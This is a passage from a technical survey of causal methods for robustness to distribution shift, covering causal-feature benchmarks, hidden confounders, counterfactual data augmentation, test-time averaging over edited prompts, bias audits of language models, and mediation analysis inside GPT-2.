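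For each set of features they trained many kinds of model, including boosted decision trees and neural networks. They tried 50 settings per method and kept the setting with the best accuracy on validation data from the training domains. This is fairer than choosing settings on data that resemble the test domain, as several of the IRM experiments in the previous section did.

Using all features gave the highest accuracy in every task, both in the training domains and in the new one, up to the margin of error. In seven tasks, the model using causal features essentially predicted the most common label for everyone. Accuracy also dropped significantly less between domains with all features in seven tasks. The drop was smaller with causal features in just one task, predicting deaths in hospital, where the causal model again predicted the most common outcome.

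Five tasks had anti-causal features. On their own, these features predicted no better than a constant in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Adding them to the causal features still improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks.

On the eight tasks with enough training domains for IRM and four related methods, none of the five improved on an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal features. Algorithms that try to find causes from data mostly returned nothing. Invariant causal prediction selected a cause in 1 of the 6 tasks to which Nastl and Hardt applied it, and the PC algorithm, which infers a graph from tests of independence, did so in 4 of 14. For unemployment, the PC algorithm selected the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is more plausibly an effect of unemployment than a cause.

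Nastl and Hardt also checked whether a few misclassified features could explain the result. They removed causal features one at a time and tried 500 random subsets of the features in each task. Subsets clearly beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly, and the better subsets all omitted the skill that the question tested. That skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer, so the exception does not support the causal approach.

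The size of the loss depends on how strictly one defines a cause. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, trained models on part of the same benchmark with randomly chosen settings. These were the average accuracies in new domains:

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
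| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

For the two ordinary methods, nearly all of the loss came from leaving out features that were only arguably causal. A diabetes model that ignores obesity omits a likely cause, so the theorem does not apply to it. The results are strong evidence against predicting from a short list of undisputed causes, but much weaker evidence against predicting from a broad list that leaves out only clear non-causes.

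### Did the causal mechanisms stay the same?

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the three tasks in which causal features lost the most: income, public health coverage and voting. It used Nastl and Hardt's plots to show that many features classed as causal or arguably causal had the largest concept shifts, including place of birth and race in the income task. Many non-causal features had little or no concept shift, so a model with all the features could rely on the non-causal ones in the new domain.

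Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the causal labels were wrong or unmeasured confounders were present. A third possibility is that the effects differ between places. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller classes, which improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California. Nastl and Hardt also blame the theorem's assumptions rather than its logic, so the two groups disagree less than they seem to. To choose only stable features, an analyst would need labels from several domains, and still could not be sure that the features would remain stable in the next one.

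Machlanski and colleagues also simulate a case in which the ranking reverses. Their equation is Y := aX + s(b·R) + noise, where X is the feature they call causal and R stands for the others. In training s = 1, and in the new domain s is either 1 or −1. With a single R, b = 1, all variances equal to 1 and R unrelated to X, the squared errors work out as follows:

- using X only: 1 + s²
- using both: 1 + (1 − s)²

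If the relationship between R and Y stays the same, the error is 2 without R and 1 with both features. If the relationship reverses, the error is still 2 without R but rises to 5 with both. The errors are equal at s = 0.5, so dropping R reduces the error only when the relationship has lost more than half its strength. Read literally, the equation makes R a cause of Y whose effect changes, so the simulation shows the danger of using an unstable feature rather than the advantage of using a causal one.

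### Hidden confounders

Reddy and colleagues attribute Nastl and Hardt's results to hidden confounders that are distributed differently in each environment. In the task of predicting who receives food stamps, for example, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and eligibility, but the data do not record those policies.

Such a confounder can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. In Reddy and colleagues' simulation, Y rises with X in each environment, but a regression on the pooled data gives a negative slope. IRM and group DRO made similar errors. In an invented example, hospital A treats mild cases with doses of 1 or 2, and the patients score 80 or 85 for recovery. Hospital B treats severe cases with doses of 5 or 6, and the patients score 40 or 45. An extra unit adds 5 points in either hospital,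 but the best-fitting line through all four results falls by about 9 points per unit. Restricting the model to dose, the only measured cause, therefore gives an effect with the wrong sign.

Reddy and colleagues' remedy is to give the model summaries of each environment's inputs, such as their mean and spread. With the hospital's average dose as a second input, the regression becomes:

score = 97.5 + 5 × dose − 15 × average dose

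The average dose is a proxy for severity and has the same role as a recorded confounder in back-door adjustment. It is available in a new hospital before patients' outcomes are known. In the simulation, the error fell further after adding another variable that the hidden confounder affects. This could explain why non-causal features helped in the benchmark, since they may carry information about unmeasured causes.

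Reddy and colleagues also offer a proof that a model must learn relationships specific to each environment when a hidden confounder shifts. For features Φ, prediction Ŷ and environment E, they derive:

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(Φ; Y | E) − I(Φ; Y | Ŷ)

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The first term on the right is the information the features carry about the label within an environment, and the second is the information they carry beyond the prediction. On this account, a good predictor must make the first term large, and making the features invariant is not enough.

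However, the equation does not always hold. Suppose every patient at one hospital has a mild case, receives a low dose and recovers, while every patient at another has a severe case, receives a high dose and does not recover. Dose then predicts recovery perfectly across the two hospitals but has no predictive value within either one, so the left-hand side is nonzero and the right-hand side is zero. The simulation shows that environment-specific relationships are sometimes necessary, but the proof does not establish that they always are.

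The evidence that hidden confounders shift in the real datasets is also weak. Reddy and colleagues estimated a concept shift of about 2 in seven of eight datasets, but a yes-or-no label can carry at most one bit of information.

### Shifts strong enough to matter

According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), a new domain is a useful test of causal methods only if the non-causal correlations reverse or become much noisier in it. When this happens, models that are more accurate in the training domain should not reliably be more accurate in the new one.

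In most benchmarks, causal features do predict better in new domains, a pattern that researchers call accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) audited the leading benchmarks in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* and concluded that most of them cannot measure robustness to shortcuts. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with X-rays of collapsed lungs, many of which show a chest tube that doctors inserted after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would do well at any hospital with similar records but would miss patients who had not yet been treated.

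An average can also hide failures within a benchmark. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched for test examples on which models with higher accuracy in the training domains had lower accuracy. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between accuracy in the training domains and accuracy on the new images was 0.86 overall, but −0.60 on a subset containing 77% of the images. For sketches of objects, the subset they found contained only 6% of the data.

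Searching for a negative correlation makes it more likely that one will be found by chance, so the researchers measured the final correlations on models that were not used in the search. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and was close to zero among the most frequently misclassified examples. The chest X-ray subset also contained more disorders of the lining around the lungs.

Experiments with artificial shifts support the condition. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that specialized methods significantly outperformed ERM only when an extreme spurious correlation reversed, and that even then they did much worse than a model trained without the shortcut. The large gains for IRM in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* also came from complete reversals.

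None of this undermines Nastl and Hardt's advice for real populations like the ones they studied, as opposed to constructed tests. Their results suggest that shifts between such populations are often too mild to make non-causal features harmful. They leave it to supporters of causal methods to provide real datasets where these methods succeed, and suggest predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals as a candidate.

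### Learning when to use a non-causal feature

If the best set of features depends on the shift, a model could choose its features separately for each environment. Zuo and Wang propose a method that does this, which they call environment-adaptive covariate selection. Their running example has two causes, of which only C₂ is measured:

- Y := C₁ + C₂ + noise
- X := C₁ − C₂ + noise

X does not affect Y, but it is a proxy for the missing cause C₁. If every variance is 1, predicting from C₂ alone gives a squared error of 2, and adding X reduces it to 1.5. If the average of C₁ then shifts by 2, the error rises to 6 without X and 2.5 with it, so the proxy becomes more valuable. If X instead gains extra noise with variance w, the error with X is 1.5 + w/4, which is higher than the error without X when w exceeds 2.

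The extra noise increases the spread of X, which anyone can observe without labels. The method uses such signs in four steps:

1. Train one predictor for each candidate set of features on the pooled data.
2. In each training environment, measure the error of every predictor and summarize the inputs, for example by their means, spreads and correlations.
3. Train a selector that takes the summary and chooses the predictor likely to have the lowest error, or a weighted average of several.
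4. In a new environment, compute the summary from unlabelled inputs and apply the selector.

Zuo and Wang tested this on 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., treating each day as an environment and predicting rentals from four weather measurements. They also compared it with a more flexible method, in which every regression coefficient can vary with the summary:

| Method | Mean squared error |
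|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction | 47.44 |
| Ordinary regression, all features | 35.08 |
| Adaptive choice of features | 33.78 |
| Adaptive coefficients | 30.37 |

Invariant causal prediction found no stable set of features and so predicted the same value for every hour. Adapting the choice of features reduced the error of ordinary regression by about 4%, and adapting the coefficients reduced it by about 13%.

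Both adaptive methods improved on ordinary regression by less than 1% when predicting the logarithm of income from census data on US states. Adaptive coefficients can also fail badly in an unfamiliar environment. When Zuo and Wang used a fixed summary for the census data, adaptive coefficients had an error of 24.11 in Alaska, compared with 0.89 for the adaptive choice of features and 0.78 for ordinary regression.

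The selector can learn to drop a proxy only if the proxy became unreliable in some training environments. It also needs a batch of inputs from the new environment, so it cannot make a prediction from the first input alone.

Even unlimited unlabelled inputs may not be enough to tell which shift has occurred. In the running example, extra noise in C₁ and extra noise in X change the measured inputs in exactly the same way, but the first makes X more informative about Y and the second makes it less informative. No rule based on those inputs, including the method with adaptive coefficients, can be correct in both cases. Richens and Everitt's agents avoid the problem because they know which shift has occurred.

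## Edited examples in training, prediction and audits

If the available data do not vary a shortcut enough for a model to learn to ignore it, people or language models can create the variation by editing examples. Starting from a negative review, "a boring horror film", an editor can do one of two things:

- **Flip the label** by changing the words that determine it. "A gripping horror film" is a positive review of the same genre.
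- **Keep the label** by changing only the shortcut. "A boring romance" is still a negative review.

Either kind of edit breaks the association between genre and label. Suppose that 80 of 100 horror reviews are negative. Adding a copy of each with its sentiment reversed gives 80 more positive and 20 more negative horror reviews, for a total of 100 of each. Adding a romance version of every horror review and a horror version of every romance review, with the labels unchanged, gives both genres the same share of negative reviews.

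An editor has to know what the shortcut is to make edits that keep the label. Edits that flip the label could in principle work against shortcuts that nobody has noticed, because the editor only has to know what the label means.

### Training on flipped examples

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit 2,500 film reviews so that the opposite label applied. The workers had to keep each review coherent and change nothing unnecessary. They inserted sarcasm, replaced adjectives or raised a rating from 3 stars to 8. Other workers edited sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset with the same three labels as MNLI (follows, contradicts or neither). Each edit took four or five minutes and earned the worker $0.65, and the study cost $10,778 in total.

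A small recurrent network trained on the reviews had these accuracies:

| Training reviews | Original test reviews | Edited test reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Edited | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

BERT lost less accuracy on the edited reviews, but on the sentence pairs, a BERT model trained on the originals lost more than 30 points of accuracy when workers had edited the first sentence. The edits also largely removed a known flaw in SNLI. A network given only the second sentence of each original pair classified 69% of pairs correctly, because the wording of that sentence was correlated with the label. When trained on the second sentences of the combined data, the network did little better than random guessing.

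These results are weaker evidence of robustness than they look. The same pool of workers wrote the training and test edits under the same instructions, so a model could have learned the workers' habits. The combined training set of reviews was also twice as large as either half.

Kaushik and colleagues also gave each review to two workers and compared where the workers had made changes. The overlap averaged only 25.5% and fell to 16.2% for the longest reviews. A review evidently contains many words that bear on its label, and a single edit changes only some of them.

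### The same amount of ordinary data

*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) controlled for the amount of data. The study trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on 8,300 original and edited pairs from the earlier study, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, or on the 1,700 originals alone. It tested the model on MNLI, whose sentences come from more varied sources. Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals helped, but adding ordinary pairs helped just as much.

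One reason may be that an edited example repeats most of the words of its original. The set with edits contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

On one test, which appends "and false is not true" to the second sentence without changing its meaning, models trained with the edits did worse than models trained on the 1,700 originals alone. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the shortcut of predicting contradiction from negation words. They also cite evidence that editing an example takes workers about as long as writing a new one, which leaves little reason to pay for edits as training data.

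*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains why a correct edit can still mislead a model. In one example, a lady stands next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from this. Changing "eating" to "drinking" makes it a contradiction, as would changing "two" to "three". If the worker edits only the verb, the word "two" appears once with each label, just as a shortcut would, so the model learns to check verbs and ignore numbers.

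They also analyse a linear model in which training on such narrow edits can be worse than training without edits. Suppose that the useful features and the shortcut are equally strong, and that the edits change features carrying a quarter of the useful signal. The edits then remove the shortcut, but also the other three quarters of the useful signal. When the shortcut stops predicting the label, the mean squared gap from the ideal predictor is about 0.30 with the edits and 0.17 without them.

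Joshi and He then sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples at a time, half of them edits of a single type:

| Training data | Test: inserted words | Test: replaced words | Test: negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Edits that insert words | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
| Edits that replace words | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% |

Each model did best on the type of edit it was trained on and worse than an ordinarily trained model on the other types shown. Edits that replaced whole phrases transferred better, probably because they cover many kinds of change. Including more types of edit in a training set of the same size also raised accuracy on MNLI.

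Edits helped less when the model had more training data or more pretraining. On SNLI, edited data beat ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples. With the full set, BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI with edits and 59.7% without, while RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% without.

Joshi and He also found, as suspected, that among pairs with a negation word in the second sentence, contradictions were even more common in the edited data than in the originals. On MNLI pairs that contain such a word but are not contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. Workers who insert "not" to create a contradiction follow the instructions, but their edits reinforce a shortcut already in the dataset.

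Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, call this narrow focus myopia and try to correct it during training. They use invariant risk minimization to find features that predict the label in both the original and the edited data, and add a constraint on the features that an original and its edit should share. Their method raised performance in new domains by 1.0% to 5.9%. They expect myopia to be milder in sentiment analysis, where fewer features determine the label and edits are likely to change most of them. This would explain why edits have worked better on reviews than on sentence pairs.

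### Machine-written edits

Early attempts to automate the edits replaced single words. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, proceeded as follows:

1. Train a logistic regression on the words and list those with large coefficients.
2. For each listed word, look for two sentences with opposite labels that are nearly identical apart from that word, such as "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book".
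3. Keep the words with a close enough match as likely causes of the label.
4. Replace these words with antonyms throughout the training data and flip the labels.

The resulting classifiers were 12 to 25 points more accurate on human-edited reviews than classifiers trained on the originals alone. When a person supplied about 50 causal words, the method matched training on 1,700 human edits. Single-word swaps suit this classifier because it treats each word separately, but they are the kind of narrow edits that Joshi and He warn about.

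Looser edits can be more useful. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews more freely than the minimal-edit rule allows. It reports that classifiers trained on these rewrites beat those trained on the crowd workers' edits on most sentiment tests from other domains. Training on the workers' edits still worked better on tests made of human edits, which supports the suspicion that models learn the editors' habits.

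Large language models can now write edits far faster than workers can, so more of the effort goes into checking them. In DISCO, a 2023 method that *COFFEQA* (2026) describes, a large language model writes the edits, a second model trained for the task filters them, and a smaller model learns from those that remain. An edit from a single request often fails to flip the label. *iFlip* (2026) gives the model feedback on its attempts and asks it to try again, which nearly doubled the rate of successful flips but took much more computing time.

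Checking the edits appears to help. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) concerns opinions about particular aspects of a product or service, such as the food or staff at a restaurant. Accuracy on edited test pairs was 62.8% without edits in training, 68.7% with edits from a simple prompt and 74.6% with validated edits. On ordinary test data, the validated edits raised accuracy only from 87.2% to 88.4%. As in the original study, the large gain is on test data that resemble the training edits.

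Sentence pairs remain difficult even with machine-written edits. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) generated edits in several languages, trained models on them, and tested the models on human-written edits. Robustness generally improved on topic classification. On XNLI, a multilingual version of MNLI, it fell consistently in English, although training on edits in several languages at once helped in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili.

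### Averaging over edits at prediction time

Users of a language model often cannot retrain it, but they can edit what they send to it. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, use edits that keep the label:

1. Rewrite the input once for each value of the shortcut, for example with the subject as a man and as a woman.
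2. Ask the model for the probability of the label for each version.
3. Average the probabilities.

If the edits are perfect and the weights in the average do not depend on the shortcut's original value, the averaged prediction does not depend on that value either. It is then counterfactually invariant, as defined in the earlier section on penalties.

The theory assumes an anti-causal task in which the shortcut and the relevant content are independent given the label. It also assumes that the model has learned the training distribution exactly. Let p be the probability that the label is positive given the relevant content alone. For a version with shortcut value s, the model's output then satisfies:

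log-odds of output = log-odds of p + log [P(s | Y = 1) / P(s | Y = 0)]

The shortcut therefore moves every prediction by a fixed amount on the log-odds scale. Suppose that the shortcut appears in 80% of positive and 20% of negative training examples. Adding it multiplies the odds by 4, and removing it divides them by 4. If p = 0.7, the odds are 7 to 3, or 2.33. They become 9.33 with the shortcut, a probability of 0.90, and 0.58 without it, a probability of 0.37. The plain average is 0.64. The same calculation for other values gives:

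| True probability | Output with the shortcut | Output without it | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

The plain average always rises with the true probability, so it ranks cases correctly and has the best AUC possible for a predictor without the shortcut. But it is not calibrated, because 70% of the cases with a score of 0.64 are positive.

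Weighting each output by how often its version of the text occurs in the training data corrects this. Among training examples with the same content, the shortcut appears in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. Weighting the output with the shortcut by 0.62 and the output without it by 0.38 gives 0.70, the true probability. A user who lacks the training data cannot compute these weights, but Matton and colleagues estimate them from the probability that the language model assigns to each edited text. The estimate is correct only if the model's text probabilities match the training distribution and no edit is longer or more awkward than another for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

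The final method, Select-CTTA, uses a batch of unlabelled inputs to choose between the two averages. It uses the estimated weights only if three conditions hold: the shortcut noticeably changes the predictions, the weights are not concentrated almost entirely on one value, and they vary with the content in the direction the predictions imply. Otherwise it uses the plain average.

Matton and colleagues tested two tasks on six open-weight models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families. In one task, the model graded solutions to mathematics problems, and the shortcut was a sentence giving the user's opinion of the solution. In the other, it distinguished biographies of attorneys from those of paralegals, with gender as the shortcut. In the biographies used for fine-tuning, 95% of attorneys and 5% of paralegals were men. The researchers tested the models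 both with the same association and with the association reversed. These are the average AUCs for models fine-tuned to predict the whole text as well as the label:

| Method | Mathematics, same | Mathematics, reversed | Biographies, same | Biographies, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.961 | 0.062 | 0.988 | 0.271 |
| Plain average | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.912 | 0.913 |
| Estimated weights | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0.921 | 0.930 |
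| Select-CTTA | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.921 | 0.930 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced data | 0.707 | 0.688 | 0.958 | 0.938 |

Averaging performed almost as well as retraining on balanced data, but it lost accuracy where the shortcut still worked. When models were fine-tuned only to predict the labels, their text probabilities no longer reflected the training data, and the estimated weights did worse than the plain average on the reversed biographies (0.814 against 0.945). In this case, Select-CTTA correctly chose the plain average. Models without fine-tuning also improved on the reversed data, from 0.113 to 0.609 in mathematics and from 0.762 to 0.792 on the biographies.

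On the mathematics task, the plain average had an AUC of 0.700 but was so poorly calibrated that it classified only 52% of solutions correctly. Two of the three opinions, "correct" and "unsure", had mostly accompanied correct solutions in training, so two of the three edited versions pushed the model towards "correct". By the formula, a solution with an even chance of being correct gets an average of 0.65, and only solutions with less than about a 13% chance fall below 0.5. A user who needs decisions rather than rankings would have to choose a different threshold, which requires some labelled cases.

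The results also depend on texts that are easy to edit. Replacing an opinion sentence is exact. For the biographies, the researchers used Claude Opus to make the edits, screened them with Claude Sonnet and several automatic checks, and discarded those that failed. They tested only paralegals' biographies that Opus could rewrite for either gender, so the method has not been tested on biographies in which gender is harder to change. Because few of the paralegals were men, at least 228 of the 276 biographies of male paralegals in the reversed test were edited biographies of women.

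### Audits that compare prompts

Auditors use the same kind of edit to test whether a model relies on a feature. In counterfactual prompting, they change a name, a pronoun or a stated age or race in a prompt and compare the model's answers. An early example for language models is DiscrimEval, a benchmark Anthropic researchers released in 2023. In each of its 70 scenarios, a model makes an important decision about a person. The auditor varies the person's age, race and gender and compares the answers with those for a 60-year-old white man. The original study reported substantial differences for Claude 2.0.

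Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, argue that such a difference means little without a baseline. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it did so 14.1% of the time. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so most of the changes after a gender swap may only reflect the model's sensitivity to wording.

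In causal terms, each edit is a compound treatment. Nobody can change a patient's gender in a prompt without changing particular words, and the model may respond to the words rather than to the gender. Yang and colleagues therefore propose the following test:

1. Make the intended edit and record the share of the text's tokens (words or parts of words) that it changes.
2. Have a language model paraphrase the original, changing about the same share of tokens but not the meaning.
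3. Measure how far each version moves the model's answer probabilities.
4. Test whether the intended edit moves them further than the paraphrase does, across all the prompts.

Edits being compared need to change similar amounts of text, because the amount of editing can itself affect a model's answers. As the share of tokens changed by paraphrasing clinical cases rose from 5% to 60%, the rate at which one model changed its answer about home care rose from 6% to 14%.

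They applied the test to MedPerturb, a study that used 100 clinical cases and had reported that models were sensitive to gender and writing style. They ran 120 tests, covering every combination of four kinds of edit, two Llama models, three questions and five measures of change. Only five results were significant, all from adding colourful language to cases given to the smaller model. Comparing the edits only with the model's random variation on repeated runs would not have been enough. The edit's effect exceeded this variation in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but it also exceeded the effect of paraphrasing in only two of those 14.

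The test can detect real effects. When asked whether the patient was male, the two models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases after the gender was swapped. Yang and colleagues also found gender bias with biographies of professors and nurses, where changing the subject to a woman lowered the log-odds that Qwen3-32B gave to "professor" by about 0.5. The model was usually so confident that this rarely changed its answer. Gender swaps changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrases did.

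For the Llama models on DiscrimEval, none of 14 demographic contrasts was significant when compared with the paraphrase baseline, although describing a person as Black shifted the log-odds by up to 1.00. This does not contradict the findings about Claude 2.0, because the models differ.

A non-significant result does not show that a model is fair. The tests could have missed a real effect because the medical datasets were small, the corrections for multiple tests were strict, and a paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning inflates the baseline. The direction of the changes also matters. Suppose paraphrasing 100 prompts makes a model withdraw a treatment from seven patients and add it for seven others, while changing the patient from a man to a woman makes it withdraw the treatment from 14. Both edits change 14 answers, but only the gender edit disadvantages women. Yang and colleagues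 recommend a regression for such cases because it estimates both the direction and the size of an effect. The high rate at which paraphrases change answers is itself a problem, since a diagnosis should not depend on wording.

### When the edit is not the right counterfactual

A baseline accounts for the effect of rewording, but it cannot show that an edit changed only the intended feature. A first name can indicate age, class or ethnicity as well as gender, so swapping "Gladys" for "Tyler" changes more than the person's gender. An edit can also change too little. If a biography mentions a women's college, swapping only the pronouns makes the text inconsistent, but replacing the college as well may change how prestigious the person's education seems.

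A fluent edit can still be the wrong counterfactual. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) returns to the task of predicting a review's helpfulness without relying on the reviewer's sentiment. In its example, 90% of reviewers are straightforward and 10% are sarcastic, and half of each group like the product. Straightforward reviewers write in a positive tone if they like the product and a negative tone if they don't. Sarcastic reviewers write in a positive tone if they dislike it and a neutral tone if they like it.

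An editor who sees a positive review will assume that the reviewer liked the product, which is true 90% of the time, and will write a negative version. This edit is wrong for the sarcastic reviewers, who disliked the product and would have written a neutral review if they had liked it. Training on the editor's versions teaches a model to treat positive and negative reviews alike, but not to treat neutral reviews the same way. Mouli and colleagues prove that guessing the most likely context in this way does not, in general, produce counterfactual invariance.

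The error comes from abduction, the step in computing a counterfactual that requires considering every background that could have produced the text. The proposed remedy is to give the editor several plausible contexts for each text. In this example, the reviewer meant the praise in one context and did not mean it in the other.

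## Mediation analysis of paths inside a model

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through a chosen intermediate variable, the mediator. It can show which parts of a model carry the effect of editing a prompt, whereas comparing the model's answers to the two versions shows only how much the output changes. This matters when a model could reach the same answer for a sound reason or through a shortcut. In an example from *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a language model's refusal of a request might depend on an internal representation of toxicity or merely on the mention of a demographic group.

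### Direct and indirect effects

In an example from Pearl, a drug acts on a disease directly but also causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which affects the disease too, so aspirin is a mediator. Let M(x) be the value the mediator takes when the cause is x, and Y(x, m) the outcome when the cause is x and the mediator is m. As x goes from 0 (no drug) to 1 (drug), there are three effects:

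- **Total effect:** Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)). The patient takes the drug, and aspirin use changes as it normally would.
- **Natural direct effect:** Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)). The patient takes the drug, but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it.
- **Natural indirect effect:** Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)). The patient does not take the drug, but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

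The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. For example, if y = 2x + 3m + 4xm and m = x, then y goes from 0 to 9 as x goes from 0 to 1, so the total effect is 9. Changing x while holding m at 0 gives a direct effect of 2, and changing m while holding x at 0 gives an indirect effect of 3. The remaining 4 comes from the term 4xm, which is zero unless both variables change.

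Some researchers instead define the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect, which is 7 here. The mediator then accounts for 78% of the total effect rather than 33%. The studies below use both definitions, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

### Setting values inside a network

Nobody can observe Y(1, M(0)) in a patient, because it combines taking the drug with the aspirin use of a life without it. In a neural network, however, the analyst has every equation and can set any internal value. The natural indirect effect for one input takes three runs:

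1. Run the model on the original input and record the output.
2. Run it on the edited input and record the mediator's value.
3. Run it on the original input again, but replace the mediator's value with the one from step 2 and let the later layers compute as usual.

The indirect effect is the difference between the outputs of steps 3 and 1. To get the direct effect, the analyst runs the edited input with the mediator held at its original value. Front-door adjustment also uses a mediator, but mediation analysis inside a model requires no estimation for a given pair of inputs. However, the result describes only the model.

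### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought this method to language models. They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype by the probability of the one that fits it. They then replaced the profession with "man" or "woman", whichever went against the stereotype:

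| Prompt | Probability of "he" | Probability of "she" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

Each effect is the proportional change in the ratio, so the total effect here is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. The average total effect in the small version of GPT-2 was 112.3 across 2,873 prompts, built from 17 templates and 169 professions. It was 0.12 in a network of the same design with random weights, so nearly all of the effect came from training.

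The researchers first tested neurons (the individual numbers that each layer computes) at the position of the profession word as mediators. They also tested attention heads, which control how much each word's representation draws on other words. For these they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model could continue with "was caring" ("she" is the nurse, which fits the stereotype) or "was screaming" ("she" is the farmer). They changed "she" to "he" and intervened on the attention from the pronoun to the rest of the sentence.

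Intervening on ten of the 144 attention heads in the small model had the same effect as intervening on all of them, and the first six selected were in two of the middle layers. Intervening on 4% of the neurons was likewise enough to match the effect of all the neurons, and more than half of that 4% were in the word embeddings or the first hidden layer. Many of the remaining heads and neurons reduced the effect, so a small group could match the total partly because the others cancelled out to some extent.

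The heads acted almost independently, since the sum of their separate indirect effects was within about 11% of their joint effect in every version of GPT-2. In the small model, the neurons' separate effects added up to only 4.0, while their joint effect was 112.3. Vig and colleagues attribute this gap to synergy between neurons, but the choice of scale may explain some of it. For example, ten neurons that each multiply the ratio by 1.6 have separate effects of 0.6, which add up to 6. Together they multiply the ratio by 110, an effect of 109, even though no neuron changes what the others do. Vig and colleagues report that their findings held under other measures, including differences in probability.

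Testing components one at a time can therefore miss their combined effects, but there are too many groups to test them all, with about 770 trillion ways to choose ten heads from 144. Vig and colleagues built a group by repeatedly adding the head that increased the effect most, though this method may not find the best group. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) extends mediation analysis to interventions on several heads and neurons at once.

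The total effect is also an imperfect measure of bias, because it can be large even for an unbiased model. Such a model would give "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse", a ratio of 1, but should still prefer "he" after "man". If its ratio after "man" were the same 13.1, its total effect would be 12.1 rather than zero. Some of the neurons with large effects may therefore handle the ordinary meaning of "man" and "woman", and disabling them could damage the model's grammar.

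For the attention head results, the researchers dropped sentences with a negative total effect, then the quarter of the rest with the smallest effects, which left 87 of 160 for the small model. The average total effect was 0.25 on the selected sentences and 0.12 on all 160. In Transformer-XL and XLNet, which also predict the next word, a few heads also accounted for most of the effect. In BERT, which fills in missing words, the pattern depended on how the researchers scored the possible continuations.

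### Subtracting the effect of the question

Mediation analysis can also correct predictions. In visual question answering, a model receives an image and a question about it, but can often guess the answer from the question alone. On an early benchmark, always answering "yes" to questions that begin "Do you see a" was right about 90% of the time. Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual VQA*, treat this shortcut as the direct effect of the question on the answer. Their method has four steps:

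1. Train a network with three branches, which score each answer from the question alone, the image alone, and both together.
2. Combine the three scores into one. In the best-performing version, the combined score is log σ(sum of the three), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).
3. For a new question, compute the combined score again with the two branches that use the image replaced by a learned constant, the same for every answer.
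4. Subtract the second score from the first and choose the answer with the largest difference.

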